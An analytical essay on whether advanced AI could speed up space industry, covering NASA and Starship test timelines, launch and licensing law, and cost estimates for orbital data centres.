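The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews every NASA project that costs more than $250 million and reports to Congress each year. The latest review, GAO's *NASA* (2026), found that 18 projects in the phase when NASA builds and tests hardware were a combined 14 years behind schedule. Three projects accounted for about nine and a half of those years, and the other 15 were less than four months late on average. The true total is probably higher, because NASA was still reconsidering the schedules of most of its Moon projects. The previous review, GAO's *NASA* (2025), found that three of 53 projects accounted for almost half of all cost overruns since 2009.

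The table shows the three late projects and one that launched early. Each timeline starts on the date NASA chose the mission or signed the main contract or agreement.

| Project | Start | Flight | Total time | Against first official schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMAP, a probe that studies the solar wind | 2018 | September 2025 | 7 years | 3 months early |
| X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft | 2018 | October 2025 | 7.5 years | Over 3.5 years late |
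| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | 2014 | July 2025 | 11 years | Over 2.5 years late |
| Orion, a capsule for Moon crews | 2006 | April 2026, with crew | Nearly 20 years | 3 years late |

Most of this time was planned from the start. IMAP launched ahead of schedule and still took seven years. Some of that time went to procedure. A NASA project must pass formal reviews of its concept, requirements, two versions of its design, and readiness for assembly, and senior officials must approve each new phase. AI could prepare for these reviews in hours, and a private company could skip many of them.

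Waiting for a part to wear out is harder to avoid. NASA requires a 3.5-year life test for a powerful new electric thruster, and GAO reports that the test will probably end later than the planned date of January 2029. Officials can't make the thruster wear out faster, but they now expect to make up some of the delay by moving it to a different spacecraft, where it would have to run for fewer hours.

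### Fifteen flights of Starship

SpaceX tests Starship by flying early and accepting that prototypes will explode. It first launched the complete rocket in April 2023 and lost it after four minutes. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster. SpaceX lost three upper stages in a row between January and May 2025, and another exploded on a test stand in June. Two flights later that year succeeded.

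Starship's Flight 14 was the first to aim for orbit and carried 26 new Starlink satellites, according to Kite (2026) in *SpaceX preps Starship Flight 14 for historic first orbital test launch Monday*. It flew on 28 September 2026. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists 23 Starship launches up to then, including nine short hops by early prototypes.

SpaceX test-fired both Starship stages on the ground before Flight 15 (Wall, *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15 test*, October 2026). It planned a 22-hour flight and hoped to catch both stages at the Texas pad (ABC News, *SpaceX aims for first double catch of Starship*, 2026). The rocket flew in November, but SpaceX called off the booster catch (*SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*).

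SpaceX flew Starship 15 times in about 43 months, or about once every three months: twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times in 2026 by mid-November. The pace has hardly changed since 2024, although AI became far better at engineering and software over the same period. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up from AI, because SpaceX switched to a new version of the rocket in 2026, and because AI that writes code can't do physical work such as welding fuel tanks. GAO also found that two demonstrations for the lunar lander SpaceX is developing from Starship, refuelling in orbit and landing without crew, were both more than a year late.

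### Waiting for the planets

Earth and Mars line up for a fuel-efficient trip about every 26 months, and the trip takes around seven months. A small fault can therefore delay a mission by more than two years. In December 2015 NASA found a leak in the main instrument of its InSight lander, so the lander missed its March 2016 launch window and couldn't leave until May 2018.

Rockets can reach the Moon in three days and can leave in almost any week of the year, so engineers could send a corrected part within days of understanding a failure. That is a good reason to expect off-world industry there first.

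Asteroid missions take longer. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft left Earth in September 2016 and brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in September 2023. It spent roughly 27 months flying out, 29 months at Bennu and 28 months flying home. People on Earth spent much of the time at Bennu carefully mapping it, which a capable AI on board might have finished in weeks. The travel would still have taken more than four and a half years, unless the spacecraft had a much stronger engine. Missions to some asteroids can be shorter. China launched its Tianwen-2 probe in May 2025 and planned to bring back a sample from a closer asteroid after about two and a half years.

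### What instant design would save

Suppose a ten-year project spends six years on design and four on building, flying and testing. If AI made the design instantaneous, the project would still take four years. A technology that needed five such projects in sequence, each based on the results of the one before, would take 20 years instead of 50.

As a formula:

T = n × (d + h)

T is the total time, n is the number of rounds, and d and h are the design time and hardware time per round. When d falls to zero, T depends only on n and h. The table shows how much h varies across the cases above. All the totals are inferred, and most leave out the time needed to build the next machine.

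| Kind of test | Time per round | Five rounds in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starship flight | 3 months | 15 months |
| Landing on Mars | 26 months between launches | About 9 years |
| Thruster life test | 3.5 years | 17.5 years |
| The example project | 4 years | 20 years |
| Asteroid sample return | 7 years | 35 years |

Real programmes rarely consist of five equal rounds. SpaceX flew Starship 13 times before trying to reach orbit, but the rounds were short. Tests of a lunar furnace would probably reveal many faults quickly too, because a jammed hopper or a cracked lining shows up within days or weeks. Bearings, seals and solar cells would be slower to test, like the thruster. Engineers could run the slow tests alongside the fast ones, so the total time would depend on whether the slow tests repeatedly revealed faults that required redesigning the rest.

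### Cotra's yardstick

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, the AI researcher whose expectations about near-light-speed spacecraft Epoch AI had criticised, suggests a way to measure this disagreement. She takes the average rate at which people have improved physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, over roughly the past 20 years. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields by 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old rate would fit into each calendar year after that.

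Cotra describes three views of how AI could affect the pace of technological progress. On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories that make its chips and power, so progress speeds up more gradually, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who worry less about AI hold the third view, that there will be no takeoff at all. They think automated research would make progress modestly faster, or would only keep it from slowing down.

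The example project scores 2.5 on this measure, because instant design cuts it from ten years to four. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade scores 10, which would require cutting the four years of hardware work to one. To fit 200 years of progress into six months, AI would have to finish a ten-year project in about nine days. No spacecraft programme has come close to that, so the fast view depends on AI finding manufacturing methods that avoid most of today's hardware work. Cotra's examples include molecular nanotechnology (machines that build with individual molecules). If that is possible and AI can develop it quickly, past space projects are a very poor guide to how long future ones will take.

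Estimating when space industry could arrive also requires a guess at how much progress is still needed. If a self-expanding lunar factory were 40 years away at the old rate of progress, it would arrive in 16 years at a score of 2.5 and in four at a score of 10. But the score is an average over many fields, and spacecraft would probably fall below it, because a spacecraft team may wait years for one flight while a battery laboratory can test hundreds of cells at once. The score also measures only invention, so it leaves out the time an industry would need to grow from the first working design.

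### Boats, chips and barnacles

The engineer George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, thinks believers in a fast takeoff have too little experience of making things. His post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) responds to a scenario that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean. Hotz says its builders would have to deal with suppliers who send the wrong part or one that doesn't meet the specification, a device that fails at random after 20 minutes, a chip that warps in the soldering oven, and barnacles on the hull. He considers all of these problems manageable, but says the speed of the people involved is usually not what limits progress. Cheap shipping by boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make in a factory where people already do very little.

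Hotz is right that faster thinking doesn't make the boat faster, but his delays last weeks or months. If every round of a project had to wait for both a new chip and the boat, 20 rounds in sequence would take a little over six years. He also mentions air freight, which would remove most of the shipping time for anyone willing to pay. The three months for a chip include time in queues, which chipmakers already let urgent batches skip. So his examples support a delay of years after transformative AI. They support a delay of decades only if a project needs very many rounds, or if each round in space takes much longer than his do on Earth.

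Hotz thinks space suits machines much better than people, and that machines or some human-machine hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long term.

### Ways to shorten the tests

The most obvious way to shorten testing is to run many tests at once. How well this works depends on why parts fail. If a part fails at random, at a constant rate, testing 42 copies for one month yields about as much information as testing one copy for 42 months. If the part wears out slowly, all 42 copies will still show no obvious problems after a month. Engineers can run parts hotter or faster to age them sooner, but harsh conditions sometimes cause failures that would never happen in normal use and hide the ones that would.

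AI could also replace some tests with simulations. These work well for orbits and structures, where engineers know the physics and can measure the materials, but badly where nobody has measurements yet. Before OSIRIS-REx arrived at Bennu, observations from Earth had led scientists to expect a fairly smooth surface, but they found boulders almost everywhere. When the spacecraft touched the ground, the surface gave way so easily that the sampling arm sank about half a metre. Simulations improved after the visit. A more sophisticated simulation built on the earlier observations would probably have been wrong too, although an AI might have been more aware of its own uncertainty.

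A third possibility is to learn more from each test. NASA landed its Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012 by lowering it on cables from a hovering rocket stage. Engineers couldn't try the complete landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, but it worked the first time because they had spent years analysing it. SpaceX relies more on test flights because analysis is slow and expensive. AI would make analysis cheap, so even SpaceX might need fewer flights. The example project, with its six years of design and four of hardware, doesn't include this effect, because in that example better design leaves the hardware work unchanged.

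It's unclear how far that would go. If AI learned ten times as much from each flight as people do, it might have reached Starship's present state after two flights instead of 15. That would be a large one-time saving, but later improvements could still require ever more flights, as they do for human engineers. More optimistically, better methods might keep reducing the number of attempts needed, much as modern engineers can build a sound bridge without dozens of failures first.

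Sending many cheap robots to the Moon and accepting that most will fail would also save time, but it would require many rockets, which may be scarce for some years. The research firm Quilty Space expects a shortfall of around 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030 (Novelly, 2026, *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*). Robots that could build rockets would presumably end the shortage, but that would also take time.

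Repair may matter more than any of this. NASA tests a thruster for years because nobody can fix it after launch. If robots on the Moon could replace a worn bearing in an hour, a factory's owners would not need to know in advance whether it would last two years or ten. They would need spares, and the cost of shipping those from Earth would give them a reason to make better bearings later. With robots that good, a first working lunar plant seems more likely to take five or ten years than 20. It would still take that long mostly because the first few machines would run into problems that nobody had thought to simulate. For asteroids, where each mistake could add years of travel, 20 years is quite possible.

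### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Space companies need government permission as well as working machines. Nearly every country with a space programme has joined the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise their activities. This also applies on the Moon, so a company can't legally avoid oversight by building there.

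The law firm Taylor Wessing argues that autonomous AI strains this system. Under a related 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage its spacecraft cause on Earth whether or not anyone was at fault. For damage in space, such as a collision between two satellites, it pays only if there was fault. Nobody has defined fault for an AI whose decisions its makers can't explain. Taylor Wessing expects insurers to charge more for highly autonomous missions or refuse to cover them, and doubts that a state can supervise an AI it doesn't understand.

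This could make private finance harder, but it probably wouldn't stop construction. The treaty sets no minimum time for authorisation and leaves each state to decide what supervision means, so a government could decide that requiring logs and a remote shut-down switch is enough. At first, there would also be few neighbouring machines to damage. The problem would grow as more companies and countries put machines on the same few sunlit ridges near the lunar poles.

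### Launch and radio licences

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and returns to Earth under rules known as Part 450. It checks safety, national security, the payload, insurance and environmental effects, and by law it must decide within 180 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 by June 2025, and two of them had taken longer than 180 days.

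Satellites also need permission to use radio frequencies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants. The table gives some actual times.

| Approval | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Average FAA licence, as officials reported in 2024 | 151 days |
| Licence for Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket | 114 days |
| Talks with the FAA before an application | Months to years |
| FAA clearance after a Rocket Lab failure in 2023 | 36 days |
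| Radio licence for Amazon's first satellite network | 13 months |
| Radio licence for the first Starlink network | 16 months |
| Radio licence for part of the second Starlink network | 30 months |

The 151-day average leaves out the talks that applicants must hold with the FAA beforehand. The head of an industry group told Congress that these had lasted years in some cases. FAA officials attributed delays to new kinds of vehicle and incomplete applications. AI would help applicants submit complete applications, and perhaps help the FAA check them. In August 2024 the FAA's licensing office had 158 staff, about two thirds of whom worked on licences.

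Licensing has sometimes delayed a rocket that was ready to fly. SpaceX said in 2024 that Starship had been ready for its fifth flight since August but would have to wait until at least November for a licence, according to AVweb's *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*. The FAA approved the flight in October, so the wait was about two months. Over the whole test programme, explosions and redesigns caused far longer delays.

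Licensing also causes delay mainly when a company does something for the first time. Part 450 lets one licence cover many flights of the same vehicle from several sites. After the first approval, a company can repeat the same flight without applying again, although it must still coordinate with air traffic controllers.

Accidents could become a bigger problem as launches become more frequent. Between 2000 and early 2023, 50 of 433 licensed launches ended in what the FAA calls a mishap, according to Payload's *The GAO Calls for the FAA to Improve Its Mishap Investigation Process*. The launch company investigates under FAA oversight, because the agency estimated that investigating mishaps itself would take 10 to 20 times as long. At 10,000 launches a year, the same rate would produce more than 1,100 mishaps, or about three a day. If each one grounded a rocket type for 36 days, the type would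 spend most of its time grounded. Rockets would have to become far more reliable, or the FAA would have to stop grounding them for minor failures.

### Reactors and mining rights

In most places on the Moon, a factory would need power through two-week nights, and a nuclear reactor is the obvious source. The United States has put only one reactor into orbit, in 1965. Under rules from 2019, the head of the responsible agency can approve the launch of a government reactor that uses low-enriched uranium, but more highly enriched fuel requires the president's approval. Private launches need a licence from the transportation secretary.

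The safety analysis can take years, though much of it can run alongside construction. NASA published a draft environmental study for its plutonium-powered Perseverance rover in 2014 and launched the rover on schedule in 2020. A presidential order summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025) calls for a lunar reactor ready to launch by 2030. The president would also have to approve the reactor if it were risky.

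Mining rights are less settled. The Outer Space Treaty forbids any country to claim territory on the Moon or an asteroid. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, American-led principles that allow mining and let operators declare safety zones around their sites. China and Russia have not signed, and a United Nations working group is still discussing what the rules should be.

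A lender might reasonably hesitate to finance a mine whose output another country could call stolen. But no court could easily stop the mining, and unsettled rights could also lead a state to move faster if it wanted to establish control before anyone agreed on rules.

Manufacturing and resource use in space also do not fit comfortably within any American agency's existing powers, according to Morgan Lewis's *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). The government has ordered the commerce department to create a process for authorising such missions. Until that process exists, a company planning a lunar smelter could get licences for its rocket and radio without any agency having approved the smelter. Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* reports that the FCC has proposed making radio frequencies easier to get for unusual missions, under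 the heading "weird space stuff".

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The American government is now trying to remove many of these delays. The White House's executive order *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (August 2025) gave agencies 180 days to align their reviews of new spaceports and eliminate duplicates. In March 2026, the FAA finished moving all launch licences to its Part 450 rules (FAA, 2026). The agency can also waive the licence requirement if that serves the public interest, and its policy on such waivers took effect in May (FAA, 2026).

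The most far-reaching change is still a proposal. In July, the FAA (2026) proposed to waive requirements under 13 laws for commercial space licences. Morgan Lewis says these include laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species, and that the exemption would apply generally instead of case by case. The public sent in more than 10,000 comments in about a week. California objected strongly in its Attorney General's *Houston, We Have a Problem* (2026). Scherer (2026), who supports lighter rules, favoured ending one major environmental review in *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, but criticised a uniform waiver for every law and launch site. Morgan Lewis expects legal challenges, which could keep the rule in court for years.

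Smaller reforms are slow as well. In October 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial Space Licensing* proposed letting companies submit launch applications electronically. In November the department promised a hiring push and a major overhaul of the rules in 2027. Two more proposals followed in December. One would exclude a launch company's own staff from the required estimate of harm from falling debris. Novelly reports that the public had 30 days to comment on the two proposals before the FAA could start work on final versions.

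The government's targets far exceed its forecasts. The White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) sets a goal of launch sites able to support more than 1,000 launches and returns a year by 2030, over five times the 181 launches from American soil in 2025, according to Scientific American. Novelly reports a further goal of 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035. The FAA forecasts up to 507 commercial launches and returns a year by 2036, about a twentieth of that goal, according to a letter from the trade group CCIA (2026). Handmer's terawatt of satellites a year would need more than six times as many launches as the 2035 goal.

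### A state in a hurry

Law would probably not delay a determined government for long. The FAA does not license launches that the American government carries out entirely for itself, because the agency in charge of the launch handles safety. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to authorise and supervise companies' space activities, but a state running its own programme needs no outside authorisation. A state could also leave the treaty a year after giving notice.

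Environmental law binds American agencies, but Congress can make exceptions. Lawsuits had held up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline since 1970. In November 1973, a month after the Arab oil embargo began, Congress declared the environmental review sufficient and barred most further challenges. Oil was flowing by 1977, and construction took up most of the time in between.

A government in a race for lunar sites would have a similar reason to hurry. Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discusses what the first country to industrialise space could gain, including scarce orbital positions and more chances to test and improve machines. If each round of testing takes months, a two-year lead could mean several extra rounds. But the podcast also discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once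 Starship is flying regularly. A country that far ahead would have less need to bend its own rules. Its lead would also give rivals a stronger motive to interfere, perhaps by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites, which could slow everyone down.

Indecision has held NASA back more than licensing has. In 2026 the agency paused a planned space station near the Moon and stopped work on an upgraded rocket stage and its launch tower. It had lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of the 36 projects GAO reviewed reported effects from the cuts. The president also asked Congress two years in a row to cut NASA's budget by more than a fifth. Advanced AI could replace the engineers NASA lost, but it couldn't make a government keep the same plan for ten years.

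### When permits favour orbit

Rules on Earth could also push some industry into space, because a satellite doesn't need a town council's approval or a grid connection. American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid nearly five years earlier. That is about twelve times as long as the average launch licence takes, and twice as long as the slowest radio licence in the table.

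Space industry can also escape objections that would trouble a factory on the ground. In 2026 the FCC licensed the radio of Earendil-1, a test satellite that will reflect sunlight towards Earth. Opponents had raised concerns about its effects on astronomy, wildlife and aviation. Morgan Lewis reports that the FCC considered many of these concerns outside its powers, although the agency noted that it was approving a single demonstration. A company that wanted to light a field with ground-based lamps would probably have had more difficulty with objections from neighbours.

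This advantage applies mainly to satellites built on Earth, not to off-world factories, and it might disappear if a large fleet provoked new laws. California's objection to the waiver is about rocket launches, and launching 10,000 rockets a year to carry the satellites would give many more coastal towns a reason to object.

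## Orbital data centres as a test of the cost argument

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that run AI computation on solar power. Companies that want to build them hope to avoid the planning approvals and grid-connection queues that slow construction on the ground. These plans are the best current test of the argument that space industry costs too much, because they have three advantages that O'Neill's colonies and the asteroid miners lacked. The largest technology companies are already spending heavily on AI computing, several of the firms involved are very rich, and the product is information, which costs almost nothing to send to Earth. If orbital computing still can't compete, industries that must ship goods back to Earth have much worse prospects.

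### Plans and hardware in late 2026

SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, more than 100 times as many as Starlink had at the end of 2025. The FCC agreed on 25 November (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed a compact system with 72 of its processors to fly on them in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*).

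The FCC took just under ten months to approve Starmind, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). Approval took longer for the first Amazon and Starlink networks, which were both far smaller. Astronomers objected to Starmind, but the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its powers. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding radio frequencies they don't use, so they are poor evidence of when SpaceX expects to finish.

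Google launched a prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips. Google has made contact with it and is collecting data on how radiation and extreme temperatures affect the chips, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026).

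| Developer | Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Up to 1,000,000 satellites | FCC approval; first Nvidia systems due in 2027 |
| Starcloud, a start-up | 88,000 satellites, and later large stations built from 40-megawatt modules | Application filed; launched a 60 kg test satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | Application filed |
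| Google | Tight clusters of satellites with Google's own chips | Four-chip prototype in orbit |
| China's Three-Body Computing Constellation | A network of computing satellites | 12 satellites in orbit, which have run an AI model |

Licensing has not delayed the leading project so far. But all the AI hardware in orbit would fill only a small part of one ordinary data centre, and nobody has shown that a large orbital data centre could be profitable.

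### What launch has to cost

The most favourable detailed study is Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), which starts from the advantage of sunlight. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night is almost always lit, so it collects roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth and needs little or no battery storage. Whether this advantage is worth having depends on the cost of getting the panel into orbit.

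Parrack and Moorhouse put today's launch cost at roughly $1,500 a kilogram. Weinersmith used about $2,000, and SpaceX's list price for a whole Falcon 9, $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, works out at $3,360. Parrack and Moorhouse find that solar power in orbit would cost the same as round-the-clock power from an off-grid plant on Earth if launch cost about $250 a kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source of power on Earth if launch cost about $50.

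Power is only part of a data centre's cost. Their estimates of the full cost cover one gigawatt of computing, about the size of the largest new sites, over five years. Each total includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Scenario | Five-year cost, $ billion | Compared with a grid-connected site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | – |
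| Earth, off-grid with full battery storage | 42.5 | 13% more |
| Earth, off-grid solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 2% less |
| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | 48.2 | 28% more |
| Orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram | 35.0 | 7% less |
| Orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram | 30.3 | 19% less |

So electricity alone breaks even at $250, but the complete data centre breaks even at around $100. The orbital rows also differ in equipment weight as well as launch cost. The $100 case assumes equipment 17% lighter than on Earth and the $50 case assumes equipment 54% lighter, so some of the saving comes from engineering that nobody has done yet.

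Whether launch can get that cheap depends on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw it away after each flight, launch would cost about $475 a kilogram. Flying the booster ten times would bring that down to $228, flying both stages ten times to $93, and flying both 25 times to $51. Fuel and ground operations set a floor of about $13. Ten flights is fewer than the 15 or so that SpaceX typically gets from a Falcon 9 booster, but Starship's upper stage has to survive a return from orbital speed, which a Falcon booster never does. As of early 2026, SpaceX had flown one Starship booster twice and no upper stage more than once.

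These figures are also SpaceX's costs, and its prices may be higher. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Starcloud would have to pay whatever SpaceX, as a near-monopolist, charged.

### How much each kilogram may cost

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked from the other direction. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) asked how much a company could spend on each kilogram of satellite and still match a data centre on the ground. He took the cost of the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment on Earth, without the chips, as $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing. His satellite weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. The allowance follows by division:

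$10,000 per kW ÷ 40 kg per kW = $250 per kg

$40,000 per kW ÷ 40 kg per kW = $1,000 per kg

This allowance has to cover both building the satellite and launching it. The Falcon 9 list price, which covers only launch, is 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground stations and operations lowers the allowance by another $25 a kilogram. The two studies' $250 figures match only by coincidence, since Parrack and Moorhouse's figure covers only launch and is compared only with the cost of power.

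Most of the weight comes from large, simple surfaces. Turyshev estimates that one megawatt requires 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators, which together weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. Structure, propulsion, shielding and the computers bring the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, assumes far less weight per kilowatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes his figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, or about 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is less than Turyshev's radiators alone weigh. The table applies Turyshev's division to three weights per kilowatt, the heaviest of which is the top of the range Turyshev later gave for satellites that robots can repair.

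| Weight per kilowatt | Allowance if Earth costs $10,000/kW | If Earth costs $40,000/kW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kg (Musk) | $1,000 per kg | $4,000 per kg |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $250 per kg | $1,000 per kg |
| 75 kg (Turyshev, with repair) | $133 per kg | $533 per kg |

At Musk's weight and the highest costs on Earth, even a Falcon 9 would leave some money for construction. Engineers are looking for ways to get there. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar array, so that one sheet holds the solar cells and also gets rid of the heat. A nuclear reactor would do away with the panels, but Turyshev found that whether it beats solar power depends on the mission, according to Tomaswick (2026), in *Should Space Data Centers Run on Solar Panels, Nuclear Reactors, or Both?*

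In one of Parrack and Moorhouse's scenarios, 1,095 Starship flights carry about four gigawatts of computing. At 150 tonnes a flight, that is 41 kilograms per kilowatt, almost exactly Turyshev's figure, so their optimism does not rely on Musk's weight. It depends more on cheap satellites. They estimate that everything except the computing hardware costs $12,000 per kilowatt over five years at a grid-connected site on Earth. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the builder of an orbital data centre could spend at most $300 a kilogram on launch and construction together. If launch costs $100 a kilogram, that leaves $200 for construction, and less after allowing for chips that fail.

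A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* thought its satellite budget of $4 billion per gigawatt was too small. That money would have to buy propulsion, navigation, laser links, batteries, assembly and testing, though not the solar panels and radiators, which Parrack and Moorhouse count separately. It works out to about $100 a kilogram for a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with about $20 for a family car and more than $1,000 for an airliner. The objection is strong because SpaceX has to reach that price with a product it has never made. Capable robots could cut this cost more than any other, although they would also make power plants on Earth cheaper.

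### Cooling

Cooling a satellite is hard even though space is cold, because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away. The satellite must instead radiate its heat as infrared light from large panels. Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, described orbital data centres as "little volcanoes of servers" in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026).

The International Space Station's radiators radiate about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse expect about 175 from carbon-fibre panels that weigh 2.4 kilograms per square metre. Turyshev's panels weigh 5 kilograms per square metre and radiate about 100 watts per kilogram. Using Turyshev's panels instead would add roughly 5 kilograms per kilowatt to the satellite, or about $500 in launch costs at $100 a kilogram, which is small compared with a total of $35,000.

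Radiator temperature could matter more. A radiator sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and Turyshev sets his at 77°C. Parrack and Moorhouse think chips would overheat unless the coolant stayed below about 40–60°C. At 40°C, the radiators would be almost twice as heavy by Turyshev's own formula, which would raise the whole satellite to about 51 kilograms per kilowatt and lower the allowance to roughly $200–$800. Readers also found that Parrack and Moorhouse had underestimated how much heat the radiators absorb from Earth. Correcting this reduces cooling by about 8% in one case.

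None of this rules out orbital data centres, though nobody has flown radiators like these at the necessary scale. If engineers could not improve on the space station's radiators, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $250 a kilogram.

### Failed and outdated chips

On Earth, a technician can replace a dead chip in minutes. Parrack and Moorhouse take a failure rate of about 9% of chips a year from the records of a large Meta cluster. They assume the same rate in orbit, with no repairs, so 38% of the chips would be dead after five years. To account for this, they add 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

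Turyshev uses a formula for the same problem:

penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the share of satellites lost each year and T is the planned life in years. The penalty is the factor by which losses raise the cost of each year of computing. Over five years it is 1.27 if a tenth of the satellites fail each year and 1.58 if a fifth do. A 9% failure rate would give about 1.25, less than the optimists' surcharge, because most of the chips that eventually fail work for several years first. The optimists' weak assumption is the 9% rate, which comes from chips in data centres on the ground. Launch vibration and radiation could raise it, and Google's prototype is only beginning to collect evidence on this.

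Chips also go out of date. If newer chips on the ground reduced the relative value of the orbiting ones by 20% a year, Turyshev's penalty at a 10% failure rate would rise from 1.27 to 1.93. An operator on Earth can install new chips in the existing building. Parrack and Moorhouse spread a building's cost over 20 years but assume that satellites are replaced after five. Turyshev's simple division omits this difference, so his allowance of $250–$1,000 favours orbit in that respect.

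Robots might replace the hardware. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) estimated that a one-megawatt data centre would need about 400 repair and replacement jobs a year. About 70 would deal with failures or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned upgrades. Each year, the work would take 560 to 700 robot-hours and use 5.3 to 9 tonnes of cargo. Over five years, that cargo would weigh about half as much as the data centre.

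Replacing only the computing modules every four years, rather than whole satellites, reduces the cargo by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because most of the money goes on processors and memory. These figures come from a later Turyshev paper, which Tomaswick (2026) describes in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*.

In the same paper, Turyshev estimates that with launch at $100 a kilogram, orbital computing would still cost 19–29% more than computing on Earth. It would break even only if electricity on Earth cost around 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what data centres pay in Texas. At the same launch price, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that orbit would be 7% cheaper than a grid-connected site. Their figures would match Turyshev's result if everything in orbit except the computing hardware cost two to two and a half times as much as they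 assume. Satellites have exceeded their budgets by more than that, so Turyshev's estimate seems safer for the first generation.

Still, this dispute is over 20% or 30%, whereas Handmer calculated that freight for lunar goods would cost 100,000 times as much as ordinary shipping. A modest improvement in satellites or rise in the price of power on Earth could reverse Turyshev's conclusion.

### Sending data

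Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Parrack and Moorhouse point out that today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, far too little for training. Google proposes to fly satellites within about a kilometre of one another, which might allow 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second. Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking its modules to one large structure, which nobody has tried to assemble. Parrack and Moorhouse expect that, until one of these approaches works, orbital data centres will mostly run finished models rather than train new ones.

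Turyshev is more concerned about the link to the ground. A laser that peaks at 200 gigabits a second averages about 26, because satellites pass out of view and clouds block the beam. A one-megawatt satellite could therefore transfer about 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing, and a ten-megawatt satellite with the same equipment only 1.5. He concludes that services in constant contact with users on Earth are poor candidates for orbital data centres.

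That seems too pessimistic for text. If a chatbot's answer takes a third of a watt-hour, the one-megawatt satellite could send and receive about 5 megabytes per answer, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Video would come much closer to the limit. Turyshev sees better early prospects in processing images taken by other satellites, or in adding computers to communications satellites that already have the links. Those markets would be useful, but much smaller than the one SpaceX has in mind.

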